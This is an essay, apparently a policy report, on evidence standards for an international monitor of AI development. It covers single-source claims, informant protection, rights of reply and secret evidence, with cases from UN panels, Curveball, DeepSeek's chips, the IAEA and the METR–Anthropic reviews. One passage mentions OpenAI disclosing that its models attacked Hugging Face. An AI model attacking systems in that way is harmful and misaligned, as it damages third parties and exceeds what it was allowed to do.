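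The Security Council asked its sanctions committee to consider the group's recommendations and did not reject the report, according to a United Nations press release. Ethiopia, one of the accused states, openly sent its army into Somalia that December, so the group was right to worry about Ethiopian involvement. The group could have protected its work on Ethiopia by leaving out the claim about the fighters or by stating how many sources supported that claim.

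### Curveball

American intelligence agencies made a much larger mistake with an informant code-named Curveball. According to the National Security Archive, he was an Iraqi who appeared at a German refugee centre in 1999 and told German intelligence that he had helped build mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) traces how his story became a national intelligence judgement.

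The Germans passed his statements to the Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's office for human sources, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies jointly stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described the mobile laboratories to the UN Security Council four months later, and the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003.

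The file held dozens of detailed reports, which were consistent because they all came from one man, known as Curveball. The agencies had a few other sources on mobile laboratories. One was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had declared a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew his original report, and his claim still reached Powell's speech. Despite these other sources, the commission called Curveball "the central basis" of the pre-war assessments. Curveball even influenced judgements on subjects where he claimed no inside knowledge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*.

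After the invasion, investigators learned that his employer had dismissed him in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started the secret work. The agencies withdrew his reports in 2004, and in 2011 he told The Guardian that he had made the story up.

Several ordinary checks could have exposed Curveball earlier. The Defense HUMINT Service never tried to validate his account, and the Germans did not let American intelligence officers question him before the war. Confirming his employment inside Saddam Hussein's Iraq would have been hard, but the United States already had satellite photographs of a site he described, and they showed a wall where he said the trucks drove through. Analysts dismissed the wall as an Iraqi deception, so they took evidence against his account as a sign that Iraq was hiding something.

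Counting origins would have shown that the agencies' high confidence depended on Curveball telling the truth, though not that he was lying. Someone might then have taken the wall more seriously.

### Congo v. Uganda

Courts have had to decide how much weight to give such evidence. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in 1999 for invading its territory, and both sides sent the International Court of Justice large amounts of press reports, official papers and testimony. The court's judgment, *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), explains how the judges would assess this material.

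The court would treat with caution material from a single source and material that a party had prepared for the case. It would prefer evidence recorded at the time by people with direct knowledge, and would pay particular attention to reliable statements that hurt the speaker's own side. It would also give more weight to evidence that impartial people had not challenged before the lawsuit, or that came from witnesses whom experienced judges had cross-examined.

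These rules decided some of the factual disputes. Congo said that Ugandan troops took part in an airborne attack on Kitona, a base in the far west of the country, in August 1998, but the Court did not find this proved. Uganda also denied that it had been the occupying power in Ituri, a district on its border. The judges relied heavily on a June 1999 letter in which the commander of Uganda's forces in Congo appointed a governor for a new province there. He had no reason to help Congo's future lawsuit, and by writing the letter he was exercising the authority Uganda denied having. Material from Uganda's own judicial inquiry supported the letter.

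In *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka*, James Kateka, whom Uganda chose as a judge for the case, argued that the majority had been inconsistent about a volume of more than 140 documents that Congo had filed. When Congo relied on the volume for its claims about Kitona, the Court rejected the evidence as coming from "an interested source". Kateka argued that documents in it that helped Uganda should then have counted as statements against Congo's interest. This isn't very convincing, because a party that files news reports does not vouch for every line in them. But he was right that a court should be as suspicious of one side's sources as of the other's.

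The Court treated evidence from a single source with caution, but its rule allowed reliance on a source that was close to the events and had no motive to lie.

### DeepSeek and the banned chips

American officials have accused the Chinese AI company DeepSeek of training a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which require an American licence to ship to China. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek had built a new model with thousands of chips that smugglers took apart abroad and brought into China. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes Nvidia's reply that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and that the idea "seems far-fetched". There had been earlier accusations of chip smuggling. *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips* describes a criminal case against a group accused of using a fake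 real estate company to ship banned chips to China through Malaysia.

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters anonymously that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official said the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia and that DeepSeek was expected to remove technical signs of having used them. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

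Nobody directly denied the official's claim. Nvidia declined to comment, DeepSeek did not respond, and the Chinese embassy objected only in general terms to the politicisation of trade. Nvidia's "far-fetched" remark was about The Information's earlier report.

Reuters called the official's statement a "confirmation" of the chips' use, but The Information's sources could have relied on the same intelligence or even included the same official. Two former White House staff quoted by Reuters treated the accusation as true but offered no evidence of their own. A second Reuters story, *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*, repeated the official's claim. The administration was divided over selling chips to China, so the official may have had a reason to make DeepSeek look bad.

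Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that in June a panel of government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The vote shows that officials were willing to act against DeepSeek, but it does not confirm the claim about Inner Mongolia.

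### The evidence in DeepSeek's published weights

Much better evidence appeared in November. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes how researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in the weights of DeepSeek's V4 models. DeepSeek had published these weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, when it released the models in April.

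Developers begin training by setting a model's weights to random numbers, which a formula generates from a starting value called a seed. The chip's design affects where each number goes. Training changes the weights but leaves a faint trace of the original numbers. The researchers searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for starting numbers that matched the finished weights. The two V4 models matched chips with 148 and 152 processor cores, both Blackwell designs. DeepSeek's V3, from 2024, matched the older Hopper generation, which DeepSeek had disclosed using.

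Coincidence can't explain the result. The best accidental match in a search that large should reach about 8 sigma (a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation), but the strongest match for each of the accused companies' six models was at least 49 sigma. A flaw in the method is a more realistic concern. The researchers correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, but a method that was wrong 12% of the time would still pass that test about 5% of the time (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05). They also reproduced the match for V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, on real Blackwell chips.

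This finding also rests on a single source, since one group did the work. But anyone can download the weights and repeat the search, so a government doesn't have to trust the group as it had to trust the official. The researchers say the traces show how the weights were created, and that they support but don't prove the inference that Blackwells also did the training.

The traces do not show where the chips were, which matters most in establishing a breach. Chinese companies can lawfully rent Nvidia chips in other countries. One investor told AFP that the controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", according to China Money Network. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials worried in June that some firms may also have bought chips through a gap in the rules for overseas subsidiaries.

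### Jensen Huang's testimony

Other evidence soon showed that Blackwell chips had reached China, though not that DeepSeek had any there. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a company in Shanghai had offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The loan filings were not written to support a claim about smuggling, which makes them more credible under the rules in the Congo case. A borrower might invent collateral, but the filings gave the rack's serial number, which Nvidia could look up.

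On 3 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had long denied this. The admission hurt his own company's position, so it deserves the special attention the Court gave to such statements.

However, Huang may not have had much direct knowledge. When senators asked him about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that the US government is investigating for smuggling, he said Nvidia was learning about firms that may have worked with Megaspeed "through media reports, just as you are". If the same reports persuaded him that smuggling was happening, his admission adds little to them. His account of what Nvidia's staff experienced is better evidence. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip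 smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying that Megaspeed apparently "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Huang said it had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Huang also did not admit that Nvidia had broken any rule. He blamed "our customers' customers' customer", and CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that he still had "great confidence" in the company's direct customers. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. A total that large makes it more plausible that DeepSeek has some of them, but it can't show which company has which chips.

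| Part of the February claim | Public evidence by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek used Blackwells | strong: traces in the V4 weights |
| The chips were in Inner Mongolia | only the unnamed official |
| Someone broke export controls to supply DeepSeek | indirect: others got Blackwells into China |
| DeepSeek would remove signs of the chips | doubtful: some traces remained |

Although the official may have been right about everything, a monitor could adopt only the first line of the table as its own finding, and that line does not describe a breach.

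### Hard cases for a ban on single-source findings

A strict rule against publishing any finding that rests on one source would have kept the claim about 720 fighters out of the UN report and Curveball's claims about laboratories out of Powell's speech. The rule is also easy to explain to an accused state, but it would sometimes prevent a monitor from publishing findings that are clearly true.

Suppose the monitor obtains the original order for an undeclared training run, signed by the laboratory's director, and a specialist with no connection to whoever supplied it confirms that it is genuine. Two more witnesses who remember the order would add almost nothing, because the order, like the letter appointing a governor in Ituri, is itself part of the conduct in dispute. The monitor could find that the director ordered the run, but it would need other evidence that the run took place.

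Confessions are nearly as strong. When OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a monitor would have had little reason to wait for a third company to confirm it. But a company might admit to a late filing to end an inquiry into a secret training run, and a start-up might exaggerate its computing power to impress investors. The monitor should ask whether the speaker knew the facts first-hand, and whether the admission harms the speaker more than silence would. A confession also counts only against the party that makes it. If a laboratory says, "We trained the model, but the ministry told us to," the statement is a confession by the laboratory but only an accusation against the ministry.

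The hardest case is an insider who warns that something terrible is about to happen. An engineer might tell the monitor that her laboratory will start a dangerous, prohibited run in five days, but have no documents and no colleagues who will talk. The monitor may learn too late that she was right if it waits for a second source, but publishing her claim as a finding may repeat the mistake the American agencies made with Curveball.

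### How strong one source has to be

The arithmetic of odds gives a more useful rule than a ban. Let r be how many times more likely the source's evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The monitor multiplies its starting odds by r, so one source is enough for a given step when:

> r ≥ odds required for the step / starting odds

Suppose the monitor initially thinks a particular breach is 5% likely, or odds of 1 to 19. If the threshold for a confidential inquiry is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the likelihood ratio r must be at least 19/4, or about 5. If the threshold for a public finding is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, r must be at least 4 × 19 = 76.

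The engineer might reach an r of 10 if the monitor has met her and confirmed that she works on the training team. Her warning then raises the probability from 5% to 10/29, or about 34%, which is more than enough for an inquiry but far too low for a finding. To justify a finding on her word alone, the monitor would have to believe that people like her make no more than one false report of this kind for every 76 true reports they would make in the same position. It could hardly know that about someone it has only just met. An authenticated order can reach 76 more easily, since a forger would have to fool a specialist who has other documents to compare it with.

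The monitor can still warn governments. If missing a real danger would do nine times as much harm as a false warning, a warning is justified when the probability of danger is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, and the engineer's claim is much more likely than that to be true. If the deadline were six months away, the monitor should look for a second source first.

The monitor should send such a warning in confidence, give the estimate of 34%, and state plainly that it depends on one person. The warning should expire, perhaps after 14 days, unless the monitor renews it. Otherwise a false report can stay in circulation, as the fabricated one used in Powell's speech did. If the engineer turns out to be wrong, the monitor has to tell everyone who received the warning.

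| Step | When one source is enough |
|---|---|
| Confidential inquiry | the source could have known, and the claim reaches about 20% |
| Confidential warning | serious harm could come before a second source does |
| Public finding | an authenticated original record or a first-hand confession, with no expected traces missing |

The last condition comes from the Somali case. Before it publishes, the monitor should list what other evidence would exist if the claim were true, such as a jump in power use or a delivery of chips, and look for it. This helps guard against forgery, because a forged order for a training run might fool a specialist but could not increase a data centre's electricity use.

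Some sources fit two of these descriptions. An engineer who says she started the prohibited run herself is confessing, and she may lose her career for it. She is also accusing her employer, who may say she acted alone or is lying. The monitor can treat her statement as strong evidence of what she did. But she is still a lone insider on the claim that the laboratory told her to do it, so the monitor should keep investigating before it names the company.

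## Protecting sources while letting the accused answer

Suppose an engineer tells the monitor that her laboratory secretly trained a banned model in March, and the laboratory denies it. The laboratory can test her story only if it knows what she said, including the dates and the chips involved. But if few people knew those details, the laboratory could work out who talked, so the monitor has to decide how much to reveal.

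Letting the accused answer makes a finding more reliable as well as fairer. Suppose the engineer's word alone makes a breach 34% likely. If the laboratory saw the details, its reply would expose a false story 60% of the time and wrongly discredit a true one 5% of the time. If the engineer's account survived that reply, the odds of a breach would be multiplied by 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, and the probability would rise to 55%. If the laboratory saw only a vague summary and could expose 10% of false stories, the multiplier would be 0.95 / 0.90 and the probability would rise to 35%.

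### How much the accused needs to see

A laboratory usually needs the details of the charge more than the informant's name. If the monitor says that 4,000 chips at a certain site trained a model from 3 to 20 March, the laboratory can look up what those chips were doing. The name matters more when the case depends on the informant's word, because the laboratory might know she was on leave that month.

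The European Court of Human Rights has taken a similar view of criminal trials. It accepts anonymous witnesses who have good reason to be afraid, but for years it held that a conviction must not depend solely or decisively on their evidence. It now allows exceptions if other safeguards are strong enough. A monitor cannot imprison anyone, but it can badly damage a company, so it too should be reluctant to name a violator on the word of someone the accused cannot question.

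Details can identify an unnamed source. Suppose 300 employees knew about the run, 40 of them knew its start date and 12 knew which chips it used. Each fact looks safe to disclose on its own, but perhaps only five people knew both. A laboratory that records who opened which file could list those five in minutes. It could also give each suspect a slightly different version of a document and see which version the monitor quotes.

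The monitor should therefore count how many people could have known everything in a disclosure, not how many knew each fact. The informant can help with this count. If the number is too small, the monitor can leave out a detail or get it from another source. For example, an electricity supplier might be able to show when the run began.

### The UN's rules

The 2006 standards for UN panels are only advisory, and they are meant to protect both sources and the accused. A panel should check confidential information against independent sources, and if it cannot name a source, it should describe the source's office. It should also show the accused the evidence where possible, set a deadline for a reply, publish rebuttals and correct its mistakes.

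Describing a source by job works well if many people have similar jobs. Readers can tell from "an officer at the border" how the source could have known something, and the description could fit dozens of people, whereas "a manager on the pre-training team" might fit only one.

The standards do not settle what a panel should do if showing the evidence would endanger the source. Panels often write that they will then withhold the source's identity and keep the evidence in the UN's archives. This protects the source, but it prevents an undecided government from examining the evidence for itself.

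Some panels have also promised a right of reply and not delivered it. The body that took over from the Angola panel in 2000 said it would put its allegations to the people concerned. Ricart found no replies from the accused in its report's section on air transport, although that section named many people and companies.

Withholding information can also make a report look biased. Ricart relays a criticism by Alex Vines, a former member of the UN's Liberia panel, that the Angola panel left out Zambia because it feared giving Angola an excuse to invade. The published report then seemed to single out French-speaking countries, and its opponents used this against it. The panel may have been right to worry about an invasion, but it could have said that it was withholding some findings for safety reasons, without naming Zambia.

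The *Compendium* of the 2015 review of UN sanctions recommended training experts to protect informants and setting standard procedures for discussing reports with governments while the experts are still writing them. An AI monitor would need both. A government that first sees the charges a day before publication, as Rwanda did in 2012, has good reason to complain.

How long the accused should get to respond depends on what it has to answer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave the companies in a pilot assessment a draft of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* one week before publication. The draft was for notice, not approval, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. A week is probably enough for companies that took part voluntarily and know what the evaluators saw, but a state accused of hiding a training run might reasonably need a month.

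During that month the accused could delete logs or search for the informant. Before sending the notice, the monitor should copy and secure its evidence and warn the informant that the notice is about to go out. It should then publish the accused's reply with the finding and mark what it changed in response. If it discovers a mistake later, it should send the correction to everyone who received the original report.

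### Michael Sharp and Zaida Catalán

Investigators and the people who help them can be killed if they are exposed. Michael Sharp, an American, and Zaida Catalán, a Swede, belonged to the UN Group of Experts on Congo, the body that had accused Rwanda in 2012. In March 2017 they were looking into violence between the Congolese army and a militia in the Kasaï region. On 12 March they left the city of Kananga by motorcycle to meet people in the countryside, and armed men murdered them on the way. Searchers found their bodies two weeks later. Their interpreter and three motorcycle drivers disappeared.

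Catalán had recorded a meeting the day before. Journalists later had the recording translated and learned that a local man had warned that the route was dangerous, but the interpreters had told the two experts it was safe. The journalists also reported that some people who helped arrange the trip had ties to Congo's intelligence service. The government denied any part in the murders. In January 2022 a military court sentenced about fifty people to death, many of them in their absence, and gave an army colonel ten years for disobeying orders. The trial did not establish who had ordered the killings.

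The murders show how much investigators depend on interpreters, drivers and people who arrange meetings. They are not direct evidence about confidentiality rules, because no one has shown that a leaked name or report led to them. An interpreter knows who the source is and controls what the investigator hears. A monitor should bring its own interpreters when it can, and have someone else check recordings soon afterward. But anyone who seizes a recording may be able to identify the source by voice.

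A UN board of inquiry recommended clearer security guidelines, better training and more support for expert panels. These steps would protect investigators more than a witness who stays in the village. Ricart notes that in 2003 a UN panel on Congo had already recommended a witness protection programme for future panels, after struggling to keep its own sources safe.

### The 85 companies

That same panel had caused the best-known dispute between UN investigators and companies. An annex to its October 2002 report on the plunder of Congo's natural resources listed 85 companies that the panel believed had violated the OECD's voluntary guidelines on the conduct of multinational enterprises. The list included Anglo American, Barclays and De Beers. AI companies in 2026 are in a similar position because they have signed voluntary commitments and could be publicly accused of breaking them.

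Companies protested that the panel had named them without warning and without showing them its evidence, and some of those named threatened to sue. Ricart agrees that the panel usually did not attach documents to support its findings.

In January 2003 the Security Council tried to repair the process. It asked the panel to give anyone it had named, on request, the information connecting them to the illegal trade, and it invited replies. The panel held meetings in Nairobi in March, and in June it published the replies of 58 companies, people and states, out of about 160 that it had named. Its chairman wrote that the aim had not been "to blame or condemn" anyone, which is hard to believe because the report had recommended sanctions on some of those it named.

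In its final report in October 2003, the panel sorted the cases into five categories:

| Category | What it meant |
|---|---|
| Resolved | the panel and the company had settled the issue, and the company came off the list |
| Provisionally resolved | the outcome depended on promises the company still had to keep |
| Sent to OECD contact points | national offices would update or investigate the case |
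| Sent to governments | a government would investigate, or had asked for information |
| No reply | the panel kept the name on the list without comment |

The label "resolved" did not make clear whether a company had done anything wrong. A company could earn it by agreeing to be more open about its business or to correct its conduct, and the panel warned that resolving a case did not invalidate its earlier findings. The label therefore gave an innocent company no clear statement that the panel had been wrong, and it let a guilty company tell its customers that the UN had closed the case.

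An AI monitor should use separate labels for accusations it has withdrawn, breaches the company has corrected, and breaches that continue. It should also send the company its evidence before publishing, because newspapers had repeated the 2002 accusations for months before the replies appeared.

### Iran and the "alleged studies"

When the secret evidence comes from a state's spies, the monitor may not be free to show it to anyone. In 2005 the United States began sharing intelligence documents about Iran with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The documents, which reportedly came from a laptop smuggled out of Iran, described work on uranium processing, high explosives and a missile that appeared to be designed for a nuclear warhead. The agency called this work the "alleged studies".

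Iran said the documents were forgeries. It complained that the agency would not hand over copies and that the files lacked the markings a secret Iranian document would carry. In May 2008 the agency acknowledged that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not authorised to give Iran copies. Its inspectors could show Iranian officials some of the documents and describe others. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, asked the states that had supplied the material to let it share more.

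Iran did answer in part. It sent the agency a 117-page reply in 2008 and admitted developing fast-acting detonators of the kind in the documents, but said they were for civilian and conventional military uses. This admission made it less likely that the documents were entirely forged, although a clever forger would include some real work. The lack of copies gave Iran a reasonable excuse not to answer in more detail, and many non-aligned governments supported its request for the documents.

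The agency needed other evidence to make progress. In November 2011 it reported that it had also used information from more than ten states, its own interviews and other material it had collected. It judged the information "overall, credible". Some of the states may have shared the same intelligence, so an outsider could not count each state as a separate source. In 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated set of activities relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, but that these had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills. That was ten years after the first documents arrived, and Iran still rejected the conclusion.

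A monitor that refused secret intelligence would probably miss many violations. In a 2019 article, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson describe a "disclosure dilemma", in which states often know about another state's violation but keep quiet because speaking up would reveal how they found out. Carnegie and Carson gathered data on the intelligence that states gave the nuclear agency. They found that after the agency became better at protecting secrets, states shared more with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The agency gained other inspection powers in the same period, so better secrecy may not explain the whole decline in suspected facilities.

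They also warn that this arrangement gives well-informed states quiet influence, since those states choose which secrets to share. This would be a serious problem for an AI monitor. The United States and China probably have the best intelligence on each other's data centres, and neither has much reason to report itself or its allies. If a monitor relied on what they gave it, its findings would be lopsided even if every document were genuine.

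The monitor should agree on terms with a state before reading its file. The state would mark which parts the accused may see now, later or never. The monitor could use the parts marked "never" to direct its own inquiries, but no public finding should depend on them.

### Insiders at AI companies

An employee who reports an AI company is more likely to lose her job, her shares or her right to work in the country than her life. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press covered it, but most employees could not count on that much attention.

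The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. An accountant who noticed a suspicious electricity bill would have to rely on more general laws, which mostly protect people who report illegal conduct.

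Protection also depends on the type of danger. Sayidali and colleagues point out that SB 53 protects safety warnings about catastrophic risks, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It also protects covered employees who report a violation of SB 53 itself, which would be more useful to a monitor checking whether a company kept its promises.

The United States still had no federal law for AI whistleblowers in August 2026. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended it to contractors. The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

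Whistleblower laws such as California's SB 53 and the EU directive do little for someone who wants to talk to an international monitor. SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. The EU directive mainly covers reports to a person's employer, national authorities and EU bodies. In China, an engineer who told a foreign organisation about a secret data centre could go to prison for revealing state secrets.

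A treaty could require its members to protect anyone who reports to the monitor in good faith and to void contracts that forbid such reports. But I would not expect an engineer to trust that promise if her own government had ordered the training run she was reporting. Only keeping her identity secret would reliably protect her.

### METR and Anthropic's redactions

In 2026 Anthropic and METR tried several arrangements for publishing conclusions drawn from secret company records. A monitor would face many of the same questions, although METR was not investigating a breach that Anthropic denied.

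Anthropic had the most control over a review of the section of its August risk report on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto publication and remove anything it wanted. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

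On 15 October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with outside evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the evaluators would see it and publish their evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave up its veto and could require redactions only in predefined categories, although Anthropic decides what belongs in them.

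Three weeks later METR published a study, begun in August, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The redaction terms were broader. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

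Even so, METR told the public something it could not have learned from the company's own report. Anthropic had publicly put the speedup from AI at less than double. In the private version of the report, it was less certain and called it plausible that the pace had more than doubled, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

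Outsiders still have to trust METR about the rest. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other laboratories go faster.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on opaque judgement at all while the science of AI risk is so young. Companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. METR's study supports her point. Most of the team thought Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Another expert with the same evidence might have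 chosen a different number, and a reader could not tell who was right.

Her objection is weaker when the question is simpler. Most competent reviewers will agree on whether a log records a training run on 3 March. A monitor should therefore ask reviewers of secret evidence narrow factual questions, and treat their opinions about danger more cautiously.

A monitor also could not let the accused decide what counts as a trade secret. A laboratory in breach could redact the evidence and give a commercial reason. Someone independent of both sides should rule on disputed redactions, and the monitor should be free to say publicly that it thinks a redaction was unjustified.

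### Four ways to use secret evidence

A monitor has at least four ways to use evidence that it cannot publish. Each leaves the accused with a different reply:

| Device | Who can test the evidence | What the accused can still say |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | the accused, in outline | "You left out the part that clears us." |
| Cleared reviewer | a trusted outsider who reads everything | "The reviewer is biased or missed something." |
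| Cleared advocate | a lawyer who argues for the accused | "We could have explained it if you had asked us." |
| Tip used only as a lead | anyone can test what the tip led to | "Your informant planted it." |

Summaries take little effort to write, but investigators can easily make them too vague. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on foreigners whom Britain had detained as suspected terrorists. Some knew they were accused of raising money for terrorists, but the evidence linking the money to terrorism was secret. The court found this unfair because the detainees could not effectively challenge the accusation. A monitor that told a company only that it had "conducted undeclared training" would make the same mistake. The summary should give at least a period, a place and an approximate amount of computing, so that an innocent company can show what it was doing.

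A cleared reviewer can read the whole file and tell governments whether the published summary is fair. Undecided governments would trust that judgment more if they had some say in who the reviewers are. For example, each side could strike names from a list, and a country like Kazakhstan could nominate one of the reviewers.

Reviewers who hold confidential information are also targets for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and tried to reach its internal data in May through a system METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. A monitor would need stronger defences than METR's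 because foreign intelligence services would want its files.

British courts have used security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, since 1997. A special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues against it on the accused's behalf, but generally cannot discuss it with the accused. Special advocates can expose contradictions in the evidence. In 2006, one who happened to be working on two cases noticed that the government had given inconsistent accounts of the same false passport. The system works badly when only the accused knows the innocent explanation. For example, if a laboratory had rented its chips to a weather service in March, its advocate might never think to ask about the rental.

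The safest option is usually to treat secret information as a lead and look for evidence that the monitor can publish. In February 2003 an Iranian exile group publicly named a workshop in Tehran, Kalaye Electric, as part of the country's nuclear programme. Iran kept inspectors from taking samples there until August, after it had renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with nuclear material. This evidence did not depend on trusting the exiles, and Iran could still dispute where the particles came from. It said they came from contaminated imported parts, and later tests largely supported that explanation for the most highly enriched particles.

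Using tips only as leads can be unfair to the accused and risky for the source. Lawyers have criticised American drug investigators for hiding the tips that started their cases, because a defendant who doesn't know about an informant cannot ask whether the informant planted the evidence. The monitor should therefore disclose that a confidential tip prompted the inquiry, and have a cleared reviewer check whether the informant had access to what the inspectors found. A sudden inspection at exactly the right site may reveal that someone talked, so it is better to inspect several sites at once, or to wait for a routine visit if it is safe to wait.

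In the engineer's case, the monitor could begin by asking the electricity supplier for its records and adding her data centre to a list of routine inspections. If neither produced evidence it could show the laboratory, the monitor could send the laboratory a summary with dates and let a cleared advocate question her. It should then describe a breach as no more than "likely". Before each step, the monitor should show her exactly what the laboratory would learn and let her refuse, even if the case then fails.

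## Records and measurements that do not depend on testimony

A soil sample, unlike a witness, cannot be coached or threatened, but someone could swap it or add something to it. An investigator who relies on physical evidence therefore needs a chain of custody, which is a record of everyone who held the evidence, when they held it, and how they kept it from being altered. Most evidence about AI consists of computer files. These are easier to alter than soil, but anyone can copy them exactly, which gives a monitor a protection against tampering that chemists do not have.

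### How chemical weapons inspectors handle a sample

The OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, has a well-tested routine. When its inspectors collect soil or metal at a suspected attack site, they normally follow these steps:

1. An inspector photographs the spot, collects the material with clean tools and puts it in a numbered container.
2. The inspector closes the container with a numbered seal that breaks visibly if anyone opens it.
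3. Everyone who takes over the container signs for it, with the date and time, until it reaches the OPCW's own laboratory near The Hague.
4. Chemists there check the seals, split the sample into equal portions and keep some in reserve. The inspected state may keep a portion too.
5. They add control samples, some clean and some containing a chemical they chose. All the vials carry only code numbers.
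6. At least two outside laboratories, which must keep passing the OPCW's proficiency tests, analyse the vials separately.

The seals and signatures guard against someone swapping the samples in transit. The reserve portions allow a second test if somebody disputes the first, and the controls show whether a laboratory reports nerve agent in clean soil or misses it in samples the chemists spiked with it.

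Control samples can confuse outsiders. In 2018, after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, Russia's foreign minister announced that a Swiss laboratory had found signs of a different chemical, BZ, in the samples. The OPCW answered that its own chemists had put a precursor of BZ in a control vial for the laboratory to find.

Splitting a sample between two laboratories protects against a mistake by one of them, but not against problems that arose before the split. If somebody planted nerve agent in the soil before the inspectors arrived, both laboratories would correctly report it, but their agreement would not show how it got there.

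In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, a rebel-held Syrian town. Inspectors could not safely go there, so they had to accept samples that other people had collected, and they could vouch for custody only from the time they received them. The Syrian government then handed over its own samples from the town, which also contained sarin. Because the samples came from both sides of the war, it was hard to argue that the sarin was never there. The samples' agreement did not show who had brought the sarin. To establish that, a joint UN and OPCW investigation relied partly on impurities in the sarin that matched the Syrian government's stockpile.

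### The Moscow laboratory's database

A well-documented case of tampering with digital evidence comes from sport. A laboratory in Moscow tested Russian athletes for banned drugs and kept the results in a database. In 2016 an investigator for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) reported that the laboratory was hiding positive results. When a first test looked positive, a deputy sports minister decided whether to "save" the athlete. If he chose to, the laboratory reported the sample as clean.

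In October 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the database as it stood in 2015. The copy contained likely positives that the laboratory had never reported, which mattered later in cases against individual athletes, such as the biathlete Svetlana Sleptsova (CAS, 2024). WADA still wanted the original and the raw measurements behind it. In September 2018 it agreed to reinstate Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, on the condition that RUSADA and the sports ministry deliver authentic data by 31 December.

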